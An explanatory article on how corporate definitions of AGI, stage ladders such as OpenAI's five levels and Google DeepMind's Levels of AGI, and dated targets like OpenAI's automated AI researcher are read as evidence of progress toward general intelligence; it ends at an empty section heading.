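# How Corporate AI Research Agendas Are Read as Progress Toward General Intelligence

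## What companies publish and what they mean by general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several other companies say they are trying to build it, and they publish definitions, roadmaps, research targets and proposed tests. Many people treat these documents as evidence of how close AGI is, because nobody can observe that directly.

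In September 2026, Google DeepMind opened the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays about AGI. The launch essay acknowledged that current systems still fail at some basic tasks but added that "we expect those gaps to be closed soon", according to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. The Next Web, which ran Constantin's article, summed up the essay as "AGI is close, Google DeepMind says." That is a fair guess at what the essay's three writers think, but a less reliable report of the company's position, because the DeepMind Institute carries a disclaimer that its pieces are not Google's official view. The summary also gives no probability or date. Shane Legg, one of the three writers and a co-founder of Google DeepMind, puts the chance of a "minimal" AGI by 2028 at 50 per cent, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun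 safety controls, FT reports*.

### Five kinds of statement

Company documents about AGI bind their publishers to very different things, and readers often quote one kind as if it were another.

A mission definition states what the company is aiming at. The best known is in the charter that OpenAI published in 2018, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter commits OpenAI to making such systems benefit all of humanity, and OpenAI will consider the mission fulfilled even if its work only helps others achieve this. The charter gives no date for AGI and describes the timeline as uncertain. No experiment could disprove a definition. An outsider might show that a company has abandoned its aim, or that a system it calls AGI does not meet the company's own definition, but neither finding would show how far off AGI is.

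A stage ladder is an ordered list of levels, such as OpenAI's five or those Google DeepMind proposed in 2023. At most, it commits a company to the order in which systems will reach the levels. That order would be wrong if systems could do what a high level describes while still failing at a lower one. If the levels are described vaguely enough, even the order can't be tested.

Dated targets are the easiest to check. OpenAI plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and outsiders will be able to tell whether it has succeeded if they can agree on what would count. People confuse such targets, which are plans, with forecasts. Legg's 50 per cent forecast for 2028 doesn't commit Google DeepMind to anything, and neither outcome would prove him wrong. OpenAI also made a forecast, without a precise date, when it wrote in 2026 that AI doing AI research would set the pace of progress "within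 the next few years".

A company that publishes a measurement framework commits itself to a way of judging systems. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposed scoring AI systems on ten cognitive faculties against a sample of adults. Such a framework can be refuted by evidence that its tests don't measure what they are meant to, but not by a low or high score. The Google DeepMind team did offer one testable hypothesis, that a system with a serious weakness in any one faculty will probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. A system that scored badly on attention, for example, but could still do everything an ordinary adult can would count against this hypothesis.

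The last kind, a safety threshold, ties an action to a level of capability or risk. In an early example, OpenAI's charter promises that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Such a promise is firmer than a definition because a company can break it. But the clause doesn't specify who judges the odds or which projects qualify, and OpenAI would settle the specifics case by case. Legg's forecast already looks close to the trigger. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis, Legg's co-founder, now expects AGI within two to three years. But neither man means the same thing by AGI as the charter does, so their forecasts can't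 be compared directly with its trigger.

### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and that could replace human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations.

The people who later spread the term did not know of his article. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the provisional title "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Legg, who had once worked for him, came up with "artificial general intelligence". (Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date this to 2001.) The obvious alternative, "strong AI", already named a philosophical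 thesis about whether machines that behave intelligently have minds. Goertzel was not especially fond of the new phrase. He points out that no real system is general without limit, and that outside abstract mathematics nobody has a clear idea of what intelligence is.

In the book, AGI meant systems with some self-understanding and self-control that could learn to solve problems unknown to them when they were built. Gubrud had defined the term by the jobs a machine could take over, so it had two meanings almost from the start.

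Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, argues that people have come to conflate generality with superhuman ability, although the two vary independently. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models, the systems behind chatbots, were general but not very good. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, concludes that AGI arrived with those models several years ago. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI when the field was still a fringe interest, denies that today's systems qualify, because a truly intelligent machine should not need to train on the whole internet to learn what it knows. Bach is judging these systems by how efficiently they learn, and Agüera y Arcas by how open-ended their range of tasks is.

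### The definitions now in use

OpenAI's charter follows Gubrud in defining AGI by the work it can do. It requires a system to be highly autonomous and to outperform people, not just equal them, at most work, though not necessarily all. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, note that company definitions of this type do not specify whether the comparison is with the best person at each task, someone picked at random, or an average person. OpenAI has also used different wording in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, where it described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which leaves out both autonomy and economic value.

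Hassabis sets a much higher bar. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), he defined AGI as a system that can exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all." He includes the rarest achievements, such as producing a new theory of physics or founding a genre of art, as well as the physical skill of athletes. Solving open mathematical problems is not enough for him, because he thinks coming up with a breakthrough conjecture is much harder than settling one. *New AGI benchmark* (The News International, 2026) describes the test he has in mind, which is to train a system only on material from 1911 or earlier and see whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

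Legg set a lower standard on Google DeepMind's own podcast, where he defined minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. Standards within one laboratory therefore range from an ordinary adult to Einstein. Google DeepMind has also used the phrase "most cognitive tasks" in a 2025 formulation that Fletcher and Khan quote.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can do any work a remote worker could do by computer, and can carry out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own. It would not need a body. The hardware could run millions of copies, each working faster than a person, so his definition partly concerns the size of a data centre. According to Fletcher and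 Khan, his colleague Ben Mann would say "transformative AI" had arrived once AI agents could get hired for half of all jobs, weighted by money, without revealing that they are AI. A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly used profit as the measure.

These differences affect whether a system counts as generally intelligent. Suppose a firm gives a system its accounts, software, contracts and customer complaints, and the system runs for weeks without help and does better than the specialists it replaces. Suppose also that this kind of desk work makes up slightly more than half of the economy by value. The developers froze the system after training, so it keeps notes but never improves through practice. It has not proposed an important scientific theory, and it cannot control a body.

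This system meets the charter's definition, and probably Mann's too, if employers would hire it. It fails Hassabis's on invention, physical skill and learning. Business Standard's *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO* reports that he named the ability to learn from experience after training as one of the main things current systems lack. Whether the system meets Legg's definition is harder to judge, because ordinary people get better at their jobs. Whether it meets Amodei's depends on how good the specialists were, because beating competent accountants falls far short of beating Nobel laureates.

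If desk work makes up slightly less than half of the economy, the same system also fails the charter's definition. Conversely, a machine that equalled people at everything but exceeded them at nothing would meet Hassabis's definition and fail the charter's.

### The form of a reading

Most inferences from a company's document to the nearness of AGI share a form:

1. The company names X in a document.
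2. X has happened.
3. X is a large or necessary part of AGI.
4. So AGI is nearer.

X can be a capability, a level on a scale, a test score or something else the company said it would do. Any step can fail even if the others hold.

The first fails when the reader finds something in the document that isn't there. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) carried the subtitle "Less AGI, more power question", and Euronews (2026) also wrote that OpenAI was de-emphasizing AGI. But *Our principles* restated the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, which is nearly word for word the aim in the charter. Much of the text does concern who will hold power over AI, so the emphasis shifted while the mission stayed the same.

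The second step usually goes wrong when a test score is used in place of X. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed the "AGI era" at the launch of the model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026) objected that the headline scores came from mathematics, puzzles and software exploits, while OpenAI left out its own test of economically valuable tasks across 44 occupations. The blog concedes that the omission does not show Astra falls short of AGI. But that test would have been the most relevant result OpenAI could have provided for checking the claim against its charter.

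Step three rests on a definition, and an impressive X may be a small part of AGI or no part at all. Fletcher and Khan observe that search engines have beaten every living person at recalling facts for at least a decade, and nobody calls them AGI. The size of a part also doesn't determine whether it is necessary. If learning from experience is necessary, a lab that achieves it has removed one obstacle, but we still don't know how many remain. The desk-work system covers a large part of what people are paid for, but it still doesn't learn from experience.

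The conclusion can fail even when all three premises hold, because X may have arrived on schedule. AGI is then nearer only because time has passed, and someone who expected X this year has little reason to revise a forecast. A changed definition can also give a false impression of progress. In January 2026 Hassabis told Kantrowitz that AGI was five to ten years away, and later that year he said two to three. Kanchwala's article gives Hassabis's standard as human-level cognition across "a broad range of abilities", which is weaker than "all". If that phrasing is Hassabis's own, a lower standard could explain some of the shorter forecast. But he was still proposing the Einstein test, which suggests that he had changed his view of the technology while keeping much the same standard.

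### Who reads the documents, and for what

Journalists need a change to report, which pushes them towards generous versions of the first step. When OpenAI published its charter, The Next Web ran the headline "The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines with real intelligence" (2018). The charter's definition of general intelligence is about work and does not mention "real intelligence".

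Forecasters look for dates and conditions they can check later, and some search interviews for what AGI still requires. A forum post, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*, lists continual learning and "world models", meaning a general grasp of how the physical world behaves. Reasoning from such a list reverses the usual inference: the company's head names X, X has not happened, X is necessary, so AGI is not here yet. This reasoning can go wrong at the same points, and a list drawn from interviews goes out of date quickly.

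Investors want to know whether enormous spending on AI will pay off. Musser estimates that the term AGI has steered trillions of dollars of investment. Investors can also compare what a company does with what it publishes. When Kantrowitz asked Hassabis about AI companies turning to advertising, Hassabis called such choices "tells", because a company that believed AGI was imminent would have little reason to sell ads. His point is reasonable, but he runs a competitor and has an interest in making it.

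Safety researchers read company papers for admissions and promises. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, responded in Fortune (2025) to a Google DeepMind paper on AGI safety. He called it an admirable effort but said that much more was needed, citing its acknowledgement that AGI could arrive soon. His argument requires only that the developers themselves think early arrival is possible, which is reason enough to ask what precautions they have ready.

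Academic critics are more interested in why a company chose its definition. Fletcher and Khan call vendor definitions "political instruments". They argue that the wording draws attention to certain capabilities, lends legitimacy to the company's business model and influences what outsiders measure. OpenAI's definition centres on paid work, and the company now sells tools for doing that work, but this is weak evidence of motive because OpenAI wrote the definition in 2018, two years before it had a commercial product.

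## Ladders of stages and what it means to climb one

OpenAI's charter sets AGI as a goal but doesn't define stages leading to it. In July 2024 the company's leaders showed staff a scale of five levels, starting with chatbots and ending with AI that can do the work of a whole organization, and said that OpenAI was on the first. News sites soon used the scale to tell readers how far the company was from AGI. Estimating that distance from an ordered list requires several further assumptions, most of which are weak.

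### OpenAI's five levels

Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* made the scale public, relying on an OpenAI spokesperson. Executives and other senior leaders at OpenAI had drawn it up. They considered it a work in progress whose levels might change, and they wanted comments from employees, investors and the board. They also planned to show it to investors and others outside the company.

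Two sets of descriptions of the levels circulated. One comes from an OpenAI document that Bloomberg reproduced and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) copied. The other, in the text of Bloomberg's article, sets a higher standard at several levels.

| Level | OpenAI's document | Bloomberg's description |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots | AI with conversational language | Can converse with people |
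| 2. Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Solves basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3. Agents | Systems that can take actions | Can spend several days taking actions for a user |
| 4. Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | Can come up with new innovations |
| 5. Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | The same |

Whether OpenAI has reached a level depends on which definition of the level is used. A program that books a restaurant table would meet a definition that requires only taking actions, but not one that requires working on someone's behalf for several days. Similarly, a statistics package aids invention but does not invent anything itself.

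In July 2024, OpenAI's leadership told staff that the company was on level 1 and close to reaching level 2. At the same meeting, they demonstrated a research project involving GPT-4 that the company thought showed some new skills close to human reasoning. Bloomberg reported this from one anonymous source, and outsiders could not check it.

The next claim came within three months, at OpenAI's developer conference in October 2024, where Altman said that the company had "clearly got to level two" with o1, a model that works through a problem before answering. He said OpenAI used levels because the word AGI had become so overloaded. A video commentary that includes his remarks, *OpenAI: 'We Just Reached Human-level Reasoning'*, calls the claim bold but defensible, because it had probably become easier to write a reasoning problem that o1 solves and an educated adult fails than the reverse. The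 commentary also includes evidence against the claim. An early version of o1 scored only 7.7 per cent on SciCode, a benchmark of problems from scientific research, and people still outscored the models on SimpleBench, which the video's maker created. The SimpleBench result is the stronger evidence, because a human-level problem solver shouldn't score below people on it, whereas SciCode is much harder than the basic problem-solving that level 2 requires.

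OpenAI released its first agent, Operator, in January 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes a research preview that carries out tasks in its own browser by typing, clicking and scrolling. In GoTranscript's transcript of the launch, *Introducing Operator* (2025), a presenter defines agents as systems that "can do work for you independently". Operator fits the short wording of level 3, but to meet Bloomberg's wording it would have to keep working for days.

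By 2026 Altman was using a different sequence. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman sees "proactive AI" as the next big phase* reports three phases of products: chat models, then agents such as the coding system Codex, then AI that runs constantly in the background. He gave much the same sequence in a July interview, which 茄子 (2026) translated into Chinese in *奥尔特曼最新访谈* ("Altman's latest interview"), and described the coming phase as one of persistent agents that work like employees or colleagues. The sequence has no separate phases for reasoners and innovators. The idea behind level 5 still appears outside the sequence. Agarwal (2026), in *Sam Altman chalks up unusual succession plan for ChatGPT parent OpenAI*, reports that Altman ultimately wants to hand the leadership of OpenAI to an AI system.

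It is unclear whether OpenAI still uses the five levels internally. The three phases Altman described in mid-2026 were closer to a history of what the company sells. A reader who had placed OpenAI at level 3 of 5 can't translate that into a position among the phases. The company is about to enter phase 3 of 3, but readers wouldn't take that to mean it has almost finished.

### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

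Google DeepMind's scale is older and much more detailed. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, hoped it would be useful in the way the levels of autonomous driving are. The team, which includes Legg, later revised the paper as *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. They drew six principles from nine existing definitions. A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it. It should cover both how well and how widely the system performs, and include learning new skills but not physical work. Demonstrated ability should be enough, whether or not people deploy the system. Test tasks should be ones people value in real life, and the definition should mark out a path instead of a single endpoint.

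The result is a grid. Its rows show performance, and its columns separate narrow systems, which handle a clearly defined task or set of tasks, from general ones.

| Performance | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing online piecework through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
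| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | The chess and Go programs Deep Blue and AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all people | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

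From level 2 upwards, a system is compared only with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English prose is judged against that of people fluent in English. A general system is rated at the level it meets or exceeds on most tasks, so one spectacular result can't raise its rating. ChatGPT wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level in 2023, but Morris and colleagues still rated it Emerging because it did worse at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right.

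"Levels of AGI" does not specify which tasks count toward generality, whether some are compulsory, or what share a system must pass, though it suggests the share would be very high and probably not 100 percent. It also proposes no benchmark, and it acknowledges that nobody can classify systems unambiguously without one. Burnell and colleagues, who have since proposed the framework of ten cognitive faculties, describe the levels as a first step. Testers can more easily rule a level out, because they need only find things that people can typically do and the system can't.

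Google DeepMind's paper has a six-level scale for autonomy, separate from its performance levels. At level 0 a person does everything. At levels 1 to 4 AI serves as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator and then an expert that leads the work. At level 5 it is a fully autonomous agent. More capable AI makes more of these levels possible, but people choose which one to use. For example, even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, someone may want to drive for pleasure or to teach a learner. Axios wrote that neither company's levels mention AI becoming autonomous, but for Google DeepMind that is true only of the performance levels.

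The comparison with self-driving fits the autonomy scale better than the performance levels. The car industry's levels sort vehicles by how much of the driving a person still has to do, not by how well they drive compared with human drivers. OpenAI's list mixes autonomy with performance, since "Reasoners" describes an ability and "Agents" describes a way of working. This is partly why the two schemes place agents at very different levels. OpenAI put agents third of five, but Morris and colleagues thought fully autonomous agents were likely only with Exceptional AGI or superintelligence, because such an agent would also have to act as people intend without constant oversight and know when to consult them.

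### Alibaba's three stages

Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba, presented a staged plan of his own on 24 September 2025, at the company's Apsara Conference in Hangzhou. His destination was artificial superintelligence. Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025) gives the speech in English, and KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025* (2025) reports the same stages:

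- "Emergence of Intelligence", in which AI learns from humans.
- "Autonomous Action", in which it assists them by using tools and carrying out tasks.
- "Self-Iteration", in which it surpasses them.

Wu placed the industry in the stage of autonomous action, though he added that current agents mostly handle short, standardized jobs. He argued that self-iteration should follow as agents spread through the economy. In most fields, today's models learn from second-hand summaries that people have written, but these agents would gain access to raw data. They would also start to build their own training infrastructure and improve their own designs. Wu's account is disputable, but unlike OpenAI's five labels, it gives a reason why one stage should lead to another.

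ChinaTalk (2025) called the speech the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously evangelized superintelligence. The speech supports that reading of Alibaba's attitude well, but using the stages to measure the distance to AGI is riskier. The stages Wu listed in September did not include AGI. He called its arrival inevitable and described it as a beginning, but did not say where in the sequence it came. In November, Zhang (2025), in *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud*, reported a speech in which Wu named the stages as intelligent emergence, AGI and superintelligence. Zhang wrote that the industry was now entering the AGI stage, in which AGI was "no longer just a concept but a present reality". That wording is Zhang's and may be bolder than Wu's. But if the November list describes the same plan, the "autonomous action" stage had been renamed "AGI" in about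 six weeks, and a reader who compared the two reports could mistake the new name for evidence that AGI had arrived.

### From a rung to a distance

The web address of Tom's Guide's *OpenAI outlines plan for AGI* puts OpenAI a third of the way there. Dataconomy described the company as "4 levels away", and Quartz put it four steps from human-level AI. Business Insider more modestly took progress to the next level as a sign that Altman is "inching closer" to AGI.

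The fraction is odd even as arithmetic. Standing on one rung of five gives a fifth. If chatbots are the starting line, OpenAI had crossed none of the four gaps, or almost one if the "cusp" counts, which makes nearly a quarter. A third can only be a rough guess at somewhere between one rung and two. To get any such number from the list, a reader has to assume that:

1. the rungs are in the right order;
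2. each rung needs the one below it;
3. they are about equally far apart;
4. no necessary rung is missing;
5. the top rung is AGI.

Business Insider's version can do without equal spacing, but it still needs the next level to be a real part of the route.

### Order and dependence

The order of OpenAI's lower stages has held up well. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), an economics paper with later updates, divides recent history into chatbots, reasoning models and agents. It associates them with the releases of ChatGPT in November 2022, o1 in September 2024 and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in May 2025. OpenAI's leaders had put the three in this order before o1 came out, but they deserve only a little credit for that because they also decided what OpenAI would build and release next. The order also fits another company's agent, which is better evidence,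 though Anthropic could see what OpenAI was doing.

The order of the higher levels looks arbitrary. AlphaFold aids discovery, which is roughly what the short wording of level 4 requires, but it can't hold a conversation. The same problem arises even if the levels apply only to general systems, as a defender would reply, because many organizations never invent anything. A system that could run a car wash, including its bookings, wages and repairs, would do the work of an organization without having passed through level 4.

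Saying that each level depends on the one before it is a stronger claim than saying that the levels come in order. Most people learn to ride a bicycle before they learn to drive, but driving doesn't require it. If the levels are related in that way, we can infer little about the next level when a company reaches one, and a company could skip some. Goldman (2024) suggested in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* that OpenAI might do so.

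The agent stage does seem to depend on the reasoner stage. Maginative's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's o1 Models Will Accelerate the Path* reports Altman's view that level 2 would be a springboard to level 3, which makes sense because an agent with a long task has to keep working out what to do next. The car wash example suggests that nothing similar connects innovators with organizations.

### Spacing

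According to Maginative, Altman thought the step from level 1 to level 2 had taken a while but level 3 would come quickly. The release dates fit this, with o1 coming 22 months after ChatGPT and Operator four months after o1. If we count Operator as level 3 and allow four months for each later level, OpenAI would have reached level 5 in September 2025. At 22 months per level, it would get there in September 2028. OpenAI missed the earlier date, since in February 2026 Altman still described AI that can run companies as a long-term goal.

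Google DeepMind defines its levels using percentiles, but these don't establish how far apart the levels are either. Morris and colleagues warned that progress between levels may be nonlinear, and that a system able to learn new skills might advance faster. Even the relative size of the gaps depends on the unit. In percentiles, the gaps are 40 points from Competent to Expert, 9 from Expert to Exceptional and 1 from Exceptional to the top. If a million adults have some skill and their ability follows a bell curve, the same gaps are about 1.3, 1.0 and 2.4 standard deviations, which makes the last gap the largest instead of the smallest.

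The fraction of rungs a system has climbed means little, because it depends on how the stages are divided. A system at level 2 of OpenAI's five has climbed 40 per cent of the rungs. If someone split "Agents" into ten rungs according to how long the agent can work alone, from ten minutes up to several days, the same system would have climbed 2 of 14 rungs, or 14 per cent. If they split "Reasoners" into ten instead, perhaps by school year, it would have climbed 11 of 14, or 79 per cent.

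Suppose a system has climbed *k* of *n* rungs and someone splits one rung into *m*. If the system had not yet climbed that rung, its share of rungs climbed falls to *k*/(*n* + *m* − 1). If it had, its share rises to (*k* + *m* − 1)/(*n* + *m* − 1). A large enough *m* can bring the share arbitrarily close to 0 in the first case and to 1 in the second.

Researchers' ladders have different numbers of levels. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) has three and puts the best current systems on the lowest, "Embryonic AGI". On that ladder, "a third of the way" would at least have been a correct count of the levels reached.

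Splitting a rung leaves the order intact, with the system still above the chatbots and below the agents, but the order doesn't show how far apart the rungs are. At the 2024 conference, Altman said the right framework was a single exponential curve. A smooth curve has no steps, so somebody has to choose where to divide it into rungs.

### Missing rungs and the top of the ladder

The maker of the video on o1 would not trust an o1 agent with a credit card unless it were 99.99 per cent accurate, because errors compound over a long task. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish a hundred-step task without a mistake only about 37 per cent of the time, while one that is 99.99 per cent accurate will do so about 99 per cent of the time. Unless the agent can catch its own mistakes, turning a good reasoner into a useful agent will take a lot of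 work on reliability, and OpenAI's ladder has no stage for that work. The economics paper still lists running long chains of steps reliably among the things agents cannot do.

Learning from experience, which Hassabis considers a main gap in current systems, isn't on OpenAI's list either. Wu put it in his last stage, and Morris and colleagues made learning new skills part of being general at any level. Altman said at the conference that a system materially better at AI research than all of OpenAI would feel like an important discontinuity. None of OpenAI's five levels mentions AI research, although the company later set a date for an automated AI researcher.

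Goldman noticed that the term AGI doesn't appear on OpenAI's list of levels. AGI might be level 4, level 5 or a future level 6. Dataconomy added "AGI" beside level 5 in its table, and the "4 levels away" figure depends on that addition.

Level 5 may well be too high a bar for AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many general domains, and he includes systems that achieve this by combining many smaller intelligences. AI that replaced a large research company might qualify, and Tom's Guide now describes the levels in its headline as "5 steps to reach superintelligence". If level 5 is superintelligence, AGI lies somewhere below it, and the 2024 headlines overstated the distance left. But level 5 as worded covers a car wash as well as a large research company. People already run organizations, so AI that merely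 matched one would not greatly outperform them.

OpenAI's own charter gives a firmer reason to doubt that level 5 is AGI. The desk-work system imagined earlier runs for weeks without help and outperforms people at slightly more than half of the economy's work, so it meets the charter's definition of AGI. But if it never invents anything, it reaches only level 3, the level for agents.

Morris and colleagues matched existing definitions of AGI to different rungs of Google DeepMind's ladder. Agüera y Arcas's view that language models are already AGI fits Emerging, Legg's definition fits Competent, and OpenAI's charter is closest to Exceptional. Even if the rungs were equally spaced, a 2023 chatbot on the Emerging rung would have come all, half or a quarter of the way to AGI, depending on the definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) accordingly treats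 AGI as a family of related concepts with different strategic implications rather than a single threshold.

### What ordered stages are good for

Stages can still help people discuss AI progress. The economics paper lists what each kind of system can and cannot do. According to the list, chatbots can't reason reliably beyond a few steps, and reasoning models can't work beyond one session. People who disagree about AGI can still agree on whether a model works beyond one session. The order in which abilities arrive also matters for safety. Morris and colleagues gave the example of a system that becomes strong in chemical engineering before ethical reasoning.

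Axios suspected that the companies were just moving their "hand-waving from one set of words to another". That criticism fits "human-level problem-solving", which is about as vague as AGI, but it applies less to the requirement that an agent work for several days. Bloomberg published that requirement in July 2024, before OpenAI had released any agent, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the results, and anyone can now test an agent against it. The economics paper describes agents as able to persist for hours or days, so current systems come close to level 3 on duration but fall short on reliability.

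Some researchers have tried to make every level checkable in this way. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets numerical conditions for five levels. To count as "Self-Improving AI", a system must, among other things, keep increasing its capability per unit of resources for at least seven consecutive days in at least one domain. "Baby AGI" requires a minimum rate of improvement across several domains, and the assessors must publish that minimum before the audit period begins. But the scale allows thresholds to tighten over time, so results from different periods may not be comparable.

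A published ladder also binds a company only as long as the company keeps it. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy had escalating AI Safety Levels, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, with precautions for each. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) notes that the February 2026 version no longer specifies them.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a new kind of staging, in which developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI would base these thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. Perplexity has an advantage over named levels because redefining the stages can't change a model's score. But equal improvements in perplexity don't necessarily bring equal gains in ability, and the proposal uses the thresholds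 to decide when developers must provide more safeguards, without marking any of them as AGI.

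## A dated target: the automated AI researcher

During a public livestream on 28 October 2025, Altman answered a question about when AGI would happen. He said the term had become "hugely overloaded" and offered a different goal, "to have a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He said OpenAI would define what that meant rather than satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* (2025) quotes this answer under a headline that includes the phrase "full-blown AGI researchers by 2028".

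What the new target implies about AGI depends on a further argument, that AI which does AI research will soon produce much better AI.

### What OpenAI aimed for

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented the dates as a roadmap, with a "research intern" due first, by September 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, the system due in March 2028 would be fully autonomous and able to run independent research projects. Altman was more tentative, saying of both dates, "We think it is plausible" (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026). OpenAI had set a goal, but Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information described it as a "very specific prediction".

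TechRadar's headline used the term "AGI", which Altman had just set aside, although the writer later conceded that the 2028 system "won't be full AGI as such". Altman had also talked about building a "personal AGI", which may explain the slip. But he used that name for a product to help people at work and at home, and gave the 2028 date for the automated AI researcher.

Palazzolo gave a better reason to connect the target with AGI. She called AI that can do research to improve itself a "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI. She said this was one reason OpenAI had worked so hard on coding, since AI that codes well can run experiments. This process is usually called recursive self-improvement, or RSI. By September 2026, OpenAI had published a post that used the abbreviation without spelling it out. The programmer Simon Willison linked to the post and remarked, "I think it's their new AGI"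 (Willison, 2026).

The meaning of the 2028 target has already moved.

| When | What OpenAI expected by March 2028 |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | A fully autonomous AI researcher that can run independent projects |
| Mid-2026 | Possibly "a significant fraction" of its research done by AI together with its own researchers |
| September 2026 | An automated AI researcher that can work under human supervision |

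The mid-2026 wording comes from a post by Altman and Pachocki, and The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* (2026) treated it as a retreat from full autonomy. Their reasons were social. They wrote that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous, so the change is poor evidence that they had lost confidence in the technology. The new wording does make the target much easier to hit. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated, from ratings by its own models, that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. If a quarter is a significant fraction, Anthropic had met the mid-2026 version of OpenAI's target 19 months early.

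### The intern

On 6 September 2026, the same week Brockman welcomed the "AGI era", OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the first target, a research intern, "according to our measurements". By OpenAI's definition, a research intern does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", some of which would take a skilled person several days.

Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI "set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements, and published the grade". That is true, and an outside examiner would have been better. But OpenAI did not invent the definition at the last minute to suit its results. In March, six months before the deadline, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) had already described the intern as handling tasks that would take a person a few days.

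The definition sets a low bar. It specifies no success rate, and "under human direction" allows a person to step in whenever the agent goes wrong. OpenAI reported that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Those tasks take about one working day, while the definition refers to tasks that take a few. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded cases with uncertain outcomes, which probably favours tasks with clear answers.

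Most of the other figures measure how much researchers use agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Across the research organization, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The Fortune article *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as "more than three days of research output" for each human day. But OpenAI measured running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday to the total.

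Some of the evidence relates more directly to research. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, though its computing power had also grown greatly. Attendance fell at the office hours where teams helped colleagues fix broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI also sorted the agents' output using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Every kind of work had grown since January, but high-level planning was still a minimal share.

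The agents were doing a great deal of research, and people were deciding what that research should be. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) described this fairly, because OpenAI itself presented the figures as a record of its progress toward recursive self-improvement. Whether that progress also leads to AGI is a separate question.

### The November figures

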